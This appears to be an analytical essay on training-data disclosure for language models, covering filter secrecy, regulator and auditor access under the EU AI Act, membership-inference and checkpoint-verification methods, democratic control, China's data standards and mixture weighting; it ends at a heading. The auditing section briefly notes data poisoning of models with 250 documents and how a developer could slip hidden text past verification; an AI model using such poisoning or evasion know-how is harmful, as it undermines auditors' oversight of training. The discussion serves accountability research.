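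How much harm publishing a filtering rule does depends on the rule. Publishing Ai2's rule against pages full of symbols does negligible harm, but publishing a list of sites blocked for images of child abuse would lead people to the images.

Another objection is commercial. Hattingh imagines a company with a new filtering method that gives its model some ability more cheaply than known methods do. The company could announce that it filters its data and keep the method secret. That would satisfy the company, but readers would learn almost nothing.

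A more useful disclosure would give the purpose of each filter, the share of documents it removed and how often it made mistakes on different subjects. Suppose a filter for pornography removes 95% of pornographic pages but also 30% of pages about sexual health. Publishing those two numbers would reveal a serious fault without disclosing how the filter works. Outsiders would still need access to the filter to confirm the numbers.

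The EU's template for training-data summaries requires less than this. Developers must describe the measures they took to remove illegal content, but Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025) point out in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* that they need not disclose how they filtered out works whose owners had opted out. The misuse objection is therefore a reason to be careful about future rules on filters, but it has little force against the summaries the law currently requires.

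The case for confidentiality is strongest against publishing entire datasets. Whitmer and Rashkovich credit open access with exposing child abuse images in an image dataset, but the same access would have let anyone else find those images too.

### Who bears the cost

Large and small developers told the UK government that listing every work would be difficult and expensive. A single web page may contain text, photographs and video that belong to different people. Few works come with reliable records of who owns them, and developers do not use everything they collect. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, expected software to make mistakes that people would have to correct. It said that start-ups could not afford this and that new entrants would leave the market.

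A fixed cost does burden small companies more. If a list of training data costs $200,000 to prepare, that is 10% of a $2 million development budget but 0.02% of a $1 billion one.

Many people in the creative industries replied that developers must already know what they trained on and would only have to keep a record of it. They are right about the mixture weights, because the training program can't run without them. Publishing the weights would take almost no extra work, however much rivals might gain from them. The argument is weaker for individual works, because a crawler can save the address of every page without identifying who wrote its contents. A list of addresses would be much easier to compile than a list of works, but for Olmo 3 it would have had about 3 billion entries and been usable only through a search tool.

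Hugging Face told the government that documentation is not very burdensome with the right tools, and that the best-documented datasets on its site are also the most downloaded. Good documentation may attract users, but people may also document datasets more carefully when they expect them to be popular. Nobody in this argument had a reliable estimate of what documentation costs. The UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the impact assessment that accompanied its report, puts no monetary value on the costs or benefits of any option.

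Some of the costs that developers mention come from duties other than disclosure. OpenAI expected to need a legal review before every new training run to check whether more rights holders had opted out. It would need that review under any opt-out law, even one that let it keep its whole data mixture secret. Lawsuits are a separate expense, and Scannell and colleagues suggest that the risk of them could discourage some developers from launching models in the EU.

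More disclosure by other developers would reduce the burden on some small companies. Many small companies adapt a model that somebody else pretrained, and Goodwin warns that California's law may apply to a company that materially modifies such a model. If that company has to describe the pretraining data, it depends on what the original developer has told it. Lawmakers could also reduce the burden by asking less of small developers and agreeing on one disclosure format across countries. CCIA wants the EU to align its rules with those elsewhere, and several AI providers told the UK government that they would welcome close alignment with the EU.

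### Pressure on the people who choose

Publishing a data mixture would also make it easier to campaign against. A weighted list of web domains would show how much text came from one newspaper and how much from its competitor. Politicians, religious groups and advertisers could all demand changes. Curators who expected this might leave out a contested archive, even a useful one, because including it would attract more attention than omitting it.

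Some of the complaints would come from misreading the numbers. A newspaper may make up a large share of the data because it publishes a lot without a paywall, or because its prose resembles the text that the quality filter is designed to keep. A large share would not mean that the developer agreed with the newspaper's editorials, or that the model would repeat them.

A broad table, such as one showing that filtered Common Crawl made up 60% of GPT-3's training mix, is unlikely to provoke a campaign. The risk grows when the developer breaks the data down by site, language or region, but people need that detail to judge whether a model neglects them. Speakers of a minority language who see that it has almost no weight and ask for more are also putting pressure on the curators, and it is hard to see why the law should protect a company from that.

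Keeping the mixture secret still leaves curators open to pressure from people who can apply it privately, such as the company's owner, a large customer or a government official. If one of them has a source removed, the public has no way of noticing. If the company published the mixture weights, readers could compare them from one model to the next and ask about the change.

We can still only guess how curators would behave under this scrutiny. The summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic published under California's law name no specific datasets, as Goodwin observes, so publishing them can hardly have tested this. Officials are the most worrying source of pressure because they can punish a company for its choices. Showing the mixture weights only to a regulator could make this worse, since the government would know what to object to and the public would not know that it had objected.

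## The case for disclosure to regulators and auditors only

Disclosing only to regulators and auditors avoids many of the objections to publication, which depend on who sees the information. Rivals do not see a developer's mixture weights, so they cannot copy them, and auditors can examine a dataset that contains private letters or illegal images without spreading them. Confidential disclosures can also be more detailed than a public summary. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says that the public template does not require the exact mix of sources, partly to protect trade secrets.

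Disclosure to regulators and auditors produces accountability only if they can tell whether the developer's account of the data is true and are willing to act for everyone who cannot see the data.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Act already relies partly on restricted disclosure. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Officials must keep it confidential.

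Annex XI requires the developer to describe, at a minimum, the type and origin of its data, how it obtained, selected and filtered the data, the number of data points, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and biases. The developer must also explain its main design choices, including its reasons and assumptions. Orr wants the public to see reasons of this kind, but the Act gives only officials a right to read them.

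The annex does not mention mixture weights or repetition. Officials who wanted the weights could use Article 91, which lets the Commission request any further information it needs to assess a developer's compliance with the Act. They would have good reason to ask if they were checking whether a developer had described its sources honestly, but they might not if they only wondered why so little of the text was Polish, because Article 53 does not require developers to include particular languages.

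A developer that gives a misleading answer risks a fine. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office, or independent experts it appoints, evaluate the model with access to the model and its source code. The article does not mention access to the dataset, though the code might show how the developer filtered and sampled the data.

The Act also exempts developers from preparing the technical documentation if anyone can download their model's parameters under a free licence. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that could affect the whole EU market or society. Since the parameters do not reveal the training data, officials may know little more about exempt models than the public learns from the compulsory summary.

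### Auditors, opposing experts and individual requests

An auditor with access to the data can learn things that can't be learned from a written description, such as how well the data represents a population. The auditor should draw a random sample from the text as the model received it, including repeats, because a sample of the stored files would not reflect how heavily each source was weighted in training. If 1% of 10,000 documents drawn this way were in Polish, the true share of Polish documents would very probably be between 0.8% and 1.2%.

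Few outside researchers could do this under the AI Act. Its scientific panel of independent experts, which supports the AI Office, can ask the Commission to request information from a developer. Under an implementing rule, *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office* (2025), the panel can also ask to see the reply, with due regard for trade secrets. Articles 91 and 92 give university researchers outside the panel no right to apply on their own.

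A court can order a developer to open its data to the other side's experts, who have a strong incentive to search thoroughly. But someone has to sue first, and the search can miss relevant text. Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector might only look for matching strings of text, which would miss a Spanish translation of an English novel or a copy full of scanning errors. A model's output also doesn't prove that a text was in its training data, since researchers have shown that models can complete some passages word for word without having trained on them.

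Authors who do not want to sue could ask the developer directly. In paragraph 16 of its notice, the European Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped and used protected works from particular web domains that the public summary does not list. Such a request is close to a membership query, and a developer that has kept the addresses of the pages it used could answer it easily. The answers would reveal little to competitors if the developer gave them only to people who could prove they controlled the domain. Without a limit like this, a rival could submit thousands of domains and reconstruct the list of those the developer used.

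But the mechanism is voluntary, and it covers domains where rights holders have themselves made work available. A novelist whose book reached the dataset through a pirate site might get no useful answer. If the developer denied using her book, she could not rely on the AI Office to check, because the same notice says the office will not verify whether a developer used specific content.

### What a finished model reveals

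Outsiders can learn something about the data without anyone's permission. Many developers release their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A common type of tokenizer is built by starting with small pieces of text and merging the most frequent neighbours first, so the order of the merges reflects which combinations were common in the tokenizer's training data. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase et al., 2024) used this order to estimate the shares of human languages, programming languages and sources in the data used to train the tokenizers of GPT, Llama, Claude and other models.

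Such an estimate could cast doubt on a claim that a model was trained on a broad range of languages. But it describes only the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the model's training data. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) notes that it also gives only coarse proportions. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* describes another method, which infers the mixture from text the model generates, but this also gives only approximate shares.

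Identifying a single document is much harder. Membership-inference tests rely on the fact that a model usually predicts a text slightly better after training on it. Many earlier trials of these tests compared older documents in the training data with newer ones outside it, so the tests may have picked up differences in subject and style. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, designed an experiment that avoids this flaw. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model. They matched documents in 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. For comparison, they used Ai2's own run, which had the same data without the insertions.

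Even with this comparison, which no real outsider would have, the main test caught only 3.8% of the documents that the model had been trained on once. The test was set to wrongly flag 1% of documents outside the training data. Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 articles and the developer used 500 of them. The test would correctly flag 19 and wrongly flag 5. If the developer had used only 100, the test would correctly flag about 4 and wrongly flag 9. A refined version with a separate threshold for each kind of source caught 31.4%, but tests with no comparison model did little better than guessing.

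Part of the difficulty is that training a model on one text also improves its predictions of similar texts. The model got better at predicting scientific papers that the team never inserted into the training data, and that improvement was almost twice the extra improvement from inserting a particular paper.

The evidence is stronger for repeated documents and for collections. The test caught most papers once the model had seen them between four and eight times. Thirteen matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. After post-training, 89% of the average effect remained. These results come from one small model, but they suggest that a newspaper with a large archive has a much better chance of detecting that its work was used in training than someone with a single blog post.

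The newspaper would still need comparable articles that the developer definitely had not used, and a similar model to compare against. Banaei and colleagues needed only 14 pairs when they used another run of Ai2's published recipe as the comparison, but 87 when they used the model from before the 50-billion-token stage. Few outsiders could produce either for a commercial model, so a developer that keeps its recipe secret also makes its statements about the data harder to check.

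### Checking the training run

An auditor can find out more by examining the training process. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how a developer could prove its account of the training data to an auditor it trusts with its secrets. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. It gives the auditor these checkpoints, the training code, and the data in the order the model received it.

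The order of the training data must come from a fixed formula based on a cryptographic hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. A developer therefore can't train on one dataset and later make up a more respectable one to fit the result, because the new dataset would require a different order.

The auditor then tests whether the model learned from the listed documents when the developer says it did. Models predict a text especially well just after training on it and then partly forget it. For each sampled document, the auditor calculates:

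memorisation = average error on text kept out of training − error on the document

This number should jump at the first checkpoint after the model received the document. If many documents show no jump, the developer probably skipped them. Choi and colleagues tried this on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. By sampling 1% of the data, they could tell complete segments of training from segments in which they had skipped as little as 5% of the listed text. These tests used about 1.3% as much computing as the training itself.

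These tests do not work for data that the developer left off the list. Suppose a developer reports training on ten newspapers but used only nine of them, plus a library of pirated books. The auditor has a copy of the tenth newspaper and can test whether the model learned from it. But the auditor can't test for the pirated books, because the auditor doesn't have them or know that they exist.

The auditor can retrain part of the model, starting from one checkpoint and using the listed data up to the next, then compare the result with the developer's checkpoint. Small differences are normal because the hardware introduces some randomness, but a large difference suggests that the developer used other data. Choi and colleagues added undisclosed text to a single segment of training, either 5% more from a collection of code or 50% more of the same kind of web text. Retraining exposed both additions,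 which the memorisation test missed.

Retraining is expensive, so the auditor can check only a few segments. Nguyen (2026), in *SciCheck*, gives a formula for the chance of catching a developer that has fabricated a share *s* of the segments, if the auditor checks *k* of them at random and the developer cannot predict which:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

The same arithmetic applies to hidden data if retraining would expose it. Five checks will find some about 97% of the time if half the segments contain hidden data, but only about 5% of the time if 1% of them do. In Nguyen's full procedure, the verifier also does a complete training run for comparison, which brings the cost to between 1.5 and 2.3 times that of retraining the model. At that ratio, verifying a run as expensive as Olmo 3's would cost roughly $4 million to $6 million.

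A developer that puts a lot of hidden text into one segment may be caught, because the model changes more than usual there. It could avoid this by dropping an equal amount of listed text, but the memorisation test might then reveal the omission. None of these checks would detect a modest amount of hidden text in a few segments. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or deliberately planted flaws. These can involve a tiny part of the training data, such as a single novel or the 250 documents with which Souly and colleagues poisoned their models. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, because the data for it does not exist in advance.

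Disclosure to an auditor gives the auditor everything the developer wants to protect. To avoid this, Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes running the checks on computers that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The computers would run the auditor's tests on the data and checkpoints, and the auditor would receive only hashes of those files.

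Other researchers want to replace some of this trust with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider the computation needed to prove a large model's whole training process this way prohibitive. They instead prove how well the finished model performs on text the auditor chooses, which reveals little about where its abilities came from. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a way to tie a model's answers to approved datasets without revealing the datasets' contents, but it doesn't prove every step of training either.

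*Training Witnesses* (2026) comes closer to what an author needs. Under its scheme, the developer keeps a cryptographic record of training that it can add to but not rewrite, and anyone checking the record can ask whether a given text was used. But the full protection requires both the data and the model to be open. If only the model is open, the record protects against undeclared data. Models available only through a company's service have no equivalent check.

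### Relying on the people who can look

Regulators need enough staff to use their tools well. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reported that the AI Office's two units for AI regulation and for the risks of advanced models had a total of 71 people, and that about 40 more posts were expected in 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the policy group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office's staff must deal with cyberattacks and loss of control as well as training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that in August 2026 the office asked more than 30 companies about copyright alone.

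Even with more staff, the office would still depend on what companies choose to explain. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access alone leaves officials judging developers by the developers' own definitions. The article is about safety testing, but the same problem arises when a developer says it removed "low-quality" pages and officials accept its definition of quality. Martino Lena proposes that the regulator keep a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements and must explain them. If the list included filters and mixture weights, the public would at least know what officials were asking about.

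Employees may be a better source of information about training data than any of the technical tests. Someone who worked on a dataset may know whether the people in it consented. An employee who reported the pirated library could also tell the auditor which books to test for, which would make undisclosed data much easier to detect. The AI Office has opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for complaints from citizens and businesses.

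Restricted disclosure suits a regulator checking a developer's paperwork or a court deciding a case. It does much less for voters, who cannot tell whether officials studied a data mixture carefully, never looked at it, or privately pressed the developer to drop a source. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing which developers it had audited, what it had tested and what changes it had requested. Financial auditors similarly give a public opinion on a company's accounts while its detailed records stay private.

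Independent researchers would gain less from this, because they usually have questions that the auditor did not ask. A researcher might suspect that a model is abusive because its developer gave forum posts a high weight in training, but could not test that idea with only a certificate that the developer had reported the weight correctly.

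## The case for and against democratic control of training data

Even if regulators can audit a data mixture and the public can read about it, the developer may still make every choice about what goes in. Supporters of democratic control want people outside the company to have some of that power.

People often call democratic control of training data "democratising AI", but the phrase has several meanings. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found four in common use: giving more people access to AI, helping more people build it, sharing its profits, and sharing decisions about how companies develop and release it. Writers seldom say which one they mean. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examines machine-learning papers that discuss democratisation and finds that 75% state no goal for it. The stated goals are mostly about access.

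Giving more people access to training data can conflict with giving them a say over it. Releasing a dataset publicly would help small companies build models, but people whose old forum posts are in it might vote to keep it closed. Seger and colleagues give priority to shared decisions, because whether wider access is desirable depends on what the people it affects want. The aim of sharing a decision is for even people who dislike the result to accept that the process was fair.

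### Who would decide, and whether it would bind

The table lists six ways to share decisions about training data, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Does the decision bind the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | The developer or regulator, after anyone who wishes has commented | No |
| Advisory panel | The developer or regulator, after hearing invited experts and groups | No |
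| Citizens' assembly | Members chosen by lot make recommendations, and the company or government usually has the last word | Only if the company or government has committed itself in advance |
| Community control of a dataset | The community or organisation that holds the data | Yes, through a licence, but only for that data |
| Legislation | Elected lawmakers, then the agencies and courts that apply the law | Yes, for every developer the law reaches |
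| Publicly owned model | The public body that trains the model | Yes, for that model |

The order is rough because some arrangements are binding but cover little data. A community's licence covers only its own data, while a citizens' assembly might discuss the entire mixture without changing any of it. Public ownership by itself adds little to citizens' control. If engineers at a state laboratory set the weights in private, citizens would have no more say than they have over Ai2's models.

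Anyone can answer a consultation, which favours organisations with staff to spare. Seger and colleagues warn that when participants select themselves, the result has only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy. A citizens' assembly avoids this by choosing members at random, within quotas that make the group resemble the population. Members hear from experts and interested parties, discuss the question and make recommendations.

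*“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice* (Lin, 2024) describes several public consultations. In 2019, a British health research body asked two citizens' juries how much accuracy an AI system should give up to be easier to explain. In late 2022, Meta began a series of international forums on the metaverse and generative AI. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) regard Meta's forums and an Anthropic project that asked the public how a chatbot should behave as first steps, and propose milestones for judging later efforts. None of these consultations was about choosing pretraining data.

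The most detailed plan for community control came from BigScience, a research project with over 1,000 participants from 60 countries, which trained a language model called BLOOM. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite et al., 2022) sets out the plan, which relies on a chain of contracts. For example, a radio station licenses its transcripts to a regional host and states what anyone may do with them. The host passes those conditions on to each developer, who may not give copies to others. The developer may also have to replace its copy after a fixed time, so that it no longer holds texts people have withdrawn. Communities can write their own licences, as Māori groups have done, or use a template from a central organisation that signs none of the contracts.

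This gives a community a veto over its own data but no say in how much of it a developer uses. Jernite and colleagues deliberately separate control of access from the work of selecting and curating text. If a community withdraws an archive of 100 million tokens from a run of 10 trillion, the developer loses 0.001% of its training text, while the community may lose most of its presence in the model. The contracts also conflict with the openness that researchers want. If anyone can download a dataset, as with Ai2's, nobody can recall the copies when a contributor changes their mind.

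### The claim to a say

Lin bases part of the case on the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have some power over decisions that affect them. For a widely used model, those people could include almost everyone. The principle is so broad that it also covers a newspaper's choice of stories, which affects its readers, though few people think readers should vote on which stories run.

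Some political theorists prefer the narrower principle that people are entitled to a say in decisions they have to obey. Under this principle, someone who uses a chatbot for fun has little claim over its training data. A benefits claimant whose case officer relies on a model has a stronger claim, because they cannot take their case elsewhere.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* that developers who shape people's lives without listening to them fail to treat them as equals, even when the product is good. They object to defending participation only by its results, because if better models were all that mattered, there would be no reason to ask the public when a company committee could produce them.

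Wielinga and Buijsman cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019), in which an algorithm divided goods among members of a group. People did not think the algorithm fairer after its rules were explained, but they did after trying other divisions and discussing them, even though 80% of the groups kept the original division. If the same holds for training data, publishing a mixture may do little to make people accept it unless they can also influence it. But a small group can see what each member receives, which nobody can do with trillions of tokens. Wielinga and Buijsman also admit that participants may have discovered that the original division was the best available. And a company could exploit the result by holding a discussion and changing nothing.

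Another argument is based on who made the data. Seger and colleagues point out that generative AI draws economic value from centuries of human effort. They offer this as a reason to share the profits, and it supports sharing profits better than it supports sharing control. The builders of a town hall should get their wages, but having built it doesn't entitle them to decide who uses it.

The case for democratic control is stronger when the interest at stake belongs to a group. An individual author can opt out of training, but how a model represents a dialect depends on what thousands of speakers wrote, so no one speaker can determine it. Jernite and colleagues therefore say that communities, as well as individuals, should have the right to control how public resources use their language.

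Jernite and colleagues' discussion of "quality" gives the most direct reason to involve outsiders. Developers often call text in a prestigious form of a language "clean" and social media text "noisy", though some of what they count as noise is ordinary dialect. Jernite and colleagues call this habit the "politics of dirt". It stigmatises the people who write that way and discards information their usage conveys. The quality filters for Olmo 3 and LLaMA favoured different kinds of writing, and neither standard followed from the mathematics of training.

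Not every judgement of quality is political. A page of broken menus and repeated advertisements is poor training text for any community. Speakers of a dialect are best placed to correct a filter that misjudges it, and most of the public would know no more about the dialect than the engineers do. Jernite and colleagues therefore ask that speakers of every variety of a language have a say, which is different from a general vote on the data mixture.

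### Whether participation is the right remedy

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, the best-known critic of these proposals, makes five objections to broader and deeper public participation in governing AI.

One objection is that companies don't need public participation to make their choice of training data legitimate. Governments need their citizens' consent because they can force people to obey, whereas a company that selects training text forces nobody to use its model. This argument is good for many private users but poor for benefits claimants and employees when an agency or manager has chosen the model for them.

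Himmelreich also considers participation redundant because it overlaps with existing governance. Copyright, privacy and discrimination law already restrict training data, and parliaments can amend them. But these laws mostly forbid things, and the AI Act sets no minimum amount of training data for any language. A parliament could add one without a citizens' assembly, so this objection is stronger against new institutions than against democratic control in general. Himmelreich instead proposes making administration and the executive more democratic. For training data, that could mean requiring the AI Office to hear complaints in public and explain what it did about them.

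Participation also takes time and money, and Himmelreich argues that this leads to injustices. A six-day assembly of 100 people takes 600 person-days, so 30 developers each holding one a year would need 18,000. Much of the burden would fall on members of small minorities, since every developer would want to hear from them. A single assembly could instead set principles for all developers and pay its members, though its advice would be less specific.

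Himmelreich calls participation morally myopic and warns that it creates oversights. For example, a panel might debate newspapers for days and never ask how much the people who labelled the data were paid. He also doubts that participation is the right response to the injustices that motivate it. A language might have very little digital text because governments long kept it out of schools and publishing. An assembly could vote to give that language 1% of a training run, but this would mean repeating the same small amount of text, which would soon stop helping. Funding to record speakers and digitise books would help more, although an assembly could recommend that too.

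In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight common sceptical arguments they consider mistaken. They concede that democratisation may have drawbacks but caution against dismissing it too early.

A more practical worry is that the public lacks expertise. Lin notes that even lawmakers struggle to understand technology that changes this quickly. But according to an essay from Publix, a centre for journalism in Berlin, good collective decisions also need people to contribute their values. The best weights for Olmo 3 depended on the tests its team chose, so citizens could decide what a model should be good at and leave engineers to find the weights.

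Engineers might estimate, for example, that tripling the share of Welsh text in the training data would raise a model's score on Welsh questions by eight points and lower its coding score by one. People who don't know how to train a model could decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile, but they would need an honest estimate, which the developer would normally supply. An assembly would need its own experts with access to the trial runs. Otherwise, the company could steer the result by choosing which options to present.

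*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) is more pessimistic. It compares large AI systems to nuclear power and concludes that their control "can hardly be democratized", because designing and producing them takes so much technical and organisational effort. But the public can decide whether to have a reactor without running it. In 1978, Austrians voted in a referendum against opening a nuclear power station that was already finished. The comparison suggests that the public can more easily set limits on a large model than manage its data from day to day.

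### Majorities, borders and rival models

A vote on training data could leave minorities worse off. Lin reports Himmelreich's argument that majority rule can exclude marginalised people and reinforce the inequalities that participation was meant to reduce. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Andy Masley criticises the belief that most people are good and like-minded, and that democracy means discovering their values and making everyone else go along. That belief would justify removing a small religion's texts from training data because most people found them offensive.

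Random selection does not solve this. If 2% of a country speaks a minority language, a randomly chosen assembly of 100 will have two speakers on average and a 13% chance of having none. Even if a quota guarantees those two seats, the other 98 members can outvote them. Lin is more hopeful about assemblies than about simple votes, citing evidence that moderated discussion can reduce imbalances of power and individual bias. Giving a group a veto over decisions that mainly concern it would protect it more reliably. But someone would still have to decide who speaks for the group, and some of its members might want the data used.

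The people affected by a model also live in many countries. Seger and colleagues note that existing democratic institutions can deal only with decisions that stay within democratic societies. If the German parliament changed a global model's data mixture, it would affect users in Kenya who had no vote. A worldwide assembly of 1,000 people, chosen in proportion to population, would have about 350 members from India and China combined and about 40 from the United States. Governments seem unlikely to accept its decisions, and members from authoritarian countries might not feel free to speak.

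Jernite and colleagues recognised a version of this problem in their own project, whose participants could represent only a small part of the world's cultures. They feared that the people who write the first rules will protect their own interests. Their answer was to place data hosts in different regions and give local knowledge priority in local decisions. That works for separate archives but does not settle how much weight each archive should have in a shared model.

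Companies also gain good publicity by appearing to share power. Lin calls this "democracy washing" when the word "democratic" discourages people from looking closely at what a company does. Even sincere efforts may not last. Seger and colleagues mention that Twitter had planned trials of public deliberation before it changed owners. A developer could make its promise to share power more credible by saying in advance which data choices are open to change, then publishing the public's recommendations and its reasons for rejecting any of them. Because these commitments are voluntary, a new owner could still drop them.

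Another answer to all these problems is to let people choose between models. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended releasing an image generator for anyone to modify, arguing that only the Vietnamese know what is best for Vietnam. With enough variety, people would not have to agree on one mixture of training data. A Catholic school could use a model trained heavily on theology, and a software company one trained mostly on code.

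Letting customers choose among rival models protects dissenters better than any vote does. Its main weakness is that customers can't compare data mixtures that developers keep secret. Rival models may also share the same gaps if they all draw on Common Crawl and filter it in similar ways. A small community can't afford to pretrain its own large model, and although adapting an existing one helps, the community still starts from the original developer's choices. These limits are a much stronger reason to publish more about data mixtures and fund alternatives than to impose one mixture on every developer.

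### China's rules and the danger of state control

The hardest objection to answer is that public control can become government control of what models learn. China already regulates the sources and content of training data in detail.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research that does not lead to such a service. Article 7 requires developers to use lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. It also tells them to make their data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Article 4 requires services to uphold the Core Socialist Values, an official list that includes patriotism, harmony and democracy, and prohibits content that incites subversion or harms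 the nation's image.

A national standard in force since November 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), gives more exact instructions. Developers must check a random sample from each source before collecting data from it, and must not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection, they must check again and then filter everything that remains.

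Suppose a news site has 1,000 articles and a check finds that 60 of them, or 6%, break the rules. The developer must reject the whole site, including the 940 articles that nobody objected to. A portal with a million pages would pass if 10,000 of them broke the rules, because that is only 1%, and it would lose only the pages the filter caught. The threshold therefore most affects small outlets that often publish forbidden material.

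ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on an earlier draft, gives pornography, ethnic hatred and endangering national security as examples of forbidden content. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a Georgetown University research centre's translation of a draft companion standard, notes that "safety" there also covers censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A draft regulation on human-like chatbots would have gone further by telling developers to use datasets that conform to the Core Socialist Values and embody the best of traditional Chinese culture, according to GMT8 Press's *When providers carry out activities such as pre-training and optimization training* (2025).

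Other parts of the standard resemble what authors and privacy campaigners elsewhere want. Developers must not collect pages whose owners have blocked crawlers, must keep records of what they collect, and must provide a channel for complaints about intellectual property. They must also use several sources for each language and combine domestic and foreign data "reasonably", though the standard sets no proportions. The standard is recommended, not compulsory, as the "GB/T" in its number indicates. But it supports the official filing that the Interim Measures require for services able to influence public opinion, so developers have good reason to follow it. CSET's translators doubt how far officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

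These rules allowed some participation. Digital Policy Alert's *Basic Requirements for Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* records a two-week public consultation on an earlier version in October 2023. The 2025 standard's drafters included universities, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and companies such as Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, but no organisation of authors or readers. Users have a right to complain to the authorities. So neither a consultation nor a binding rule is enough to make control of training data democratic.

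Chinese citizens cannot vote the government out, and no independent court could strike down a rule the Party wants. Campaigning against the rule may be dangerous. Filtering out criticism of the government also makes it harder for people who rely on the models to find reasons to oppose the government, so these rules are harder to correct than an ordinary mistake in a data mixture.

Even an elected majority could order developers to drop the opposition's newspapers or a minority's account of its own history. A democratic law on training data would therefore need limits that hold whoever wins elections. It could ban child abuse images and private medical records, which harm identifiable people, but forbid officials to exclude a source for its political opinions. Courts would need the power to overturn exclusions. Even then, a hostile government could use broad terms in the law, such as "harmful"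 or "objective", to justify political exclusions.

The risk varies greatly with the form of democratic control. A community that withdraws its archive leaves every other source in place. A publicly owned model adds an option, as long as people remain free to use its rivals. Legislation applies to every developer, so a bad law leaves users without an alternative.

Secrecy makes state control harder to resist. SAMR's *Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025), the final version of the companion standard, applies to developers assessing themselves and to outside evaluators. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards* reports that developers must label data with its web addresses and the names of datasets and organisations. Under Article 19 of the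 Interim Measures, developers must explain their sources to inspectors, who must keep commercial secrets confidential. That confidentiality, which the EU's AI Act also requires, would hide any pressure officials privately put on developers to drop a source. A democratic government could guard against this by publishing its requests to change training data, withholding only details that would cause harm, such as the addresses of illegal images.

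## How much the data mixture shapes a model's behaviour

Removing a newspaper from the training data, or tripling the share of Welsh text, is worth arguing about only if it changes what the model does. The clearest way to find out is to train models that differ only in their data and compare them. Because this is expensive, researchers have mostly done it with models of under 10 billion parameters. They have measured skill at mathematics, code and factual questions far more often than how a model treats a dialect or a political opinion.

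### Finding good weights with small models

Until recently, developers mostly set mixture weights by intuition or by trying a few and keeping the best. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to automate the choice. They used the Pile, a public dataset of 22 sources that its makers had weighted by judgement.

They first trained a reference model of 280 million parameters with the Pile's default weights. Then they trained a second model of the same size and kept comparing the two:

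excess error = second model's error on a source − reference model's error on it

If the second model predicted a source much worse than the reference model did, it still had something to learn that the reference model had already learned, so the program raised that source's weight. Random characters would get little weight, since both models would predict them equally badly. The average of the weights over the whole run became the data mixture for a model with 8 billion parameters.

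This model's average accuracy on five tests was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a model trained with the default weights. It reached the other model's final accuracy in 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one.

| Source in the Pile | Default weight | DoReMi weight |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 11.2% | 60.6% |
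| English Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Books3 | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| Biomedical papers from PubMed Central | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |

The new model got better at predicting text from all 22 sources, even those that had lost most of their weight, such as biomedical papers. It also did better on trivia questions based on Wikipedia. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable or very unpredictable text, and that what it learns from text in between helps it with other sources.

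When the team repeated the search with trial models of 1 billion parameters, most of the extra weight went to a different collection of web pages, so there may be several good mixtures. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that existing methods for choosing the weights performed inconsistently, and traced this to inaccurate assumptions about how a model's error depends on the weights.

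### A formula for the effect of the weights

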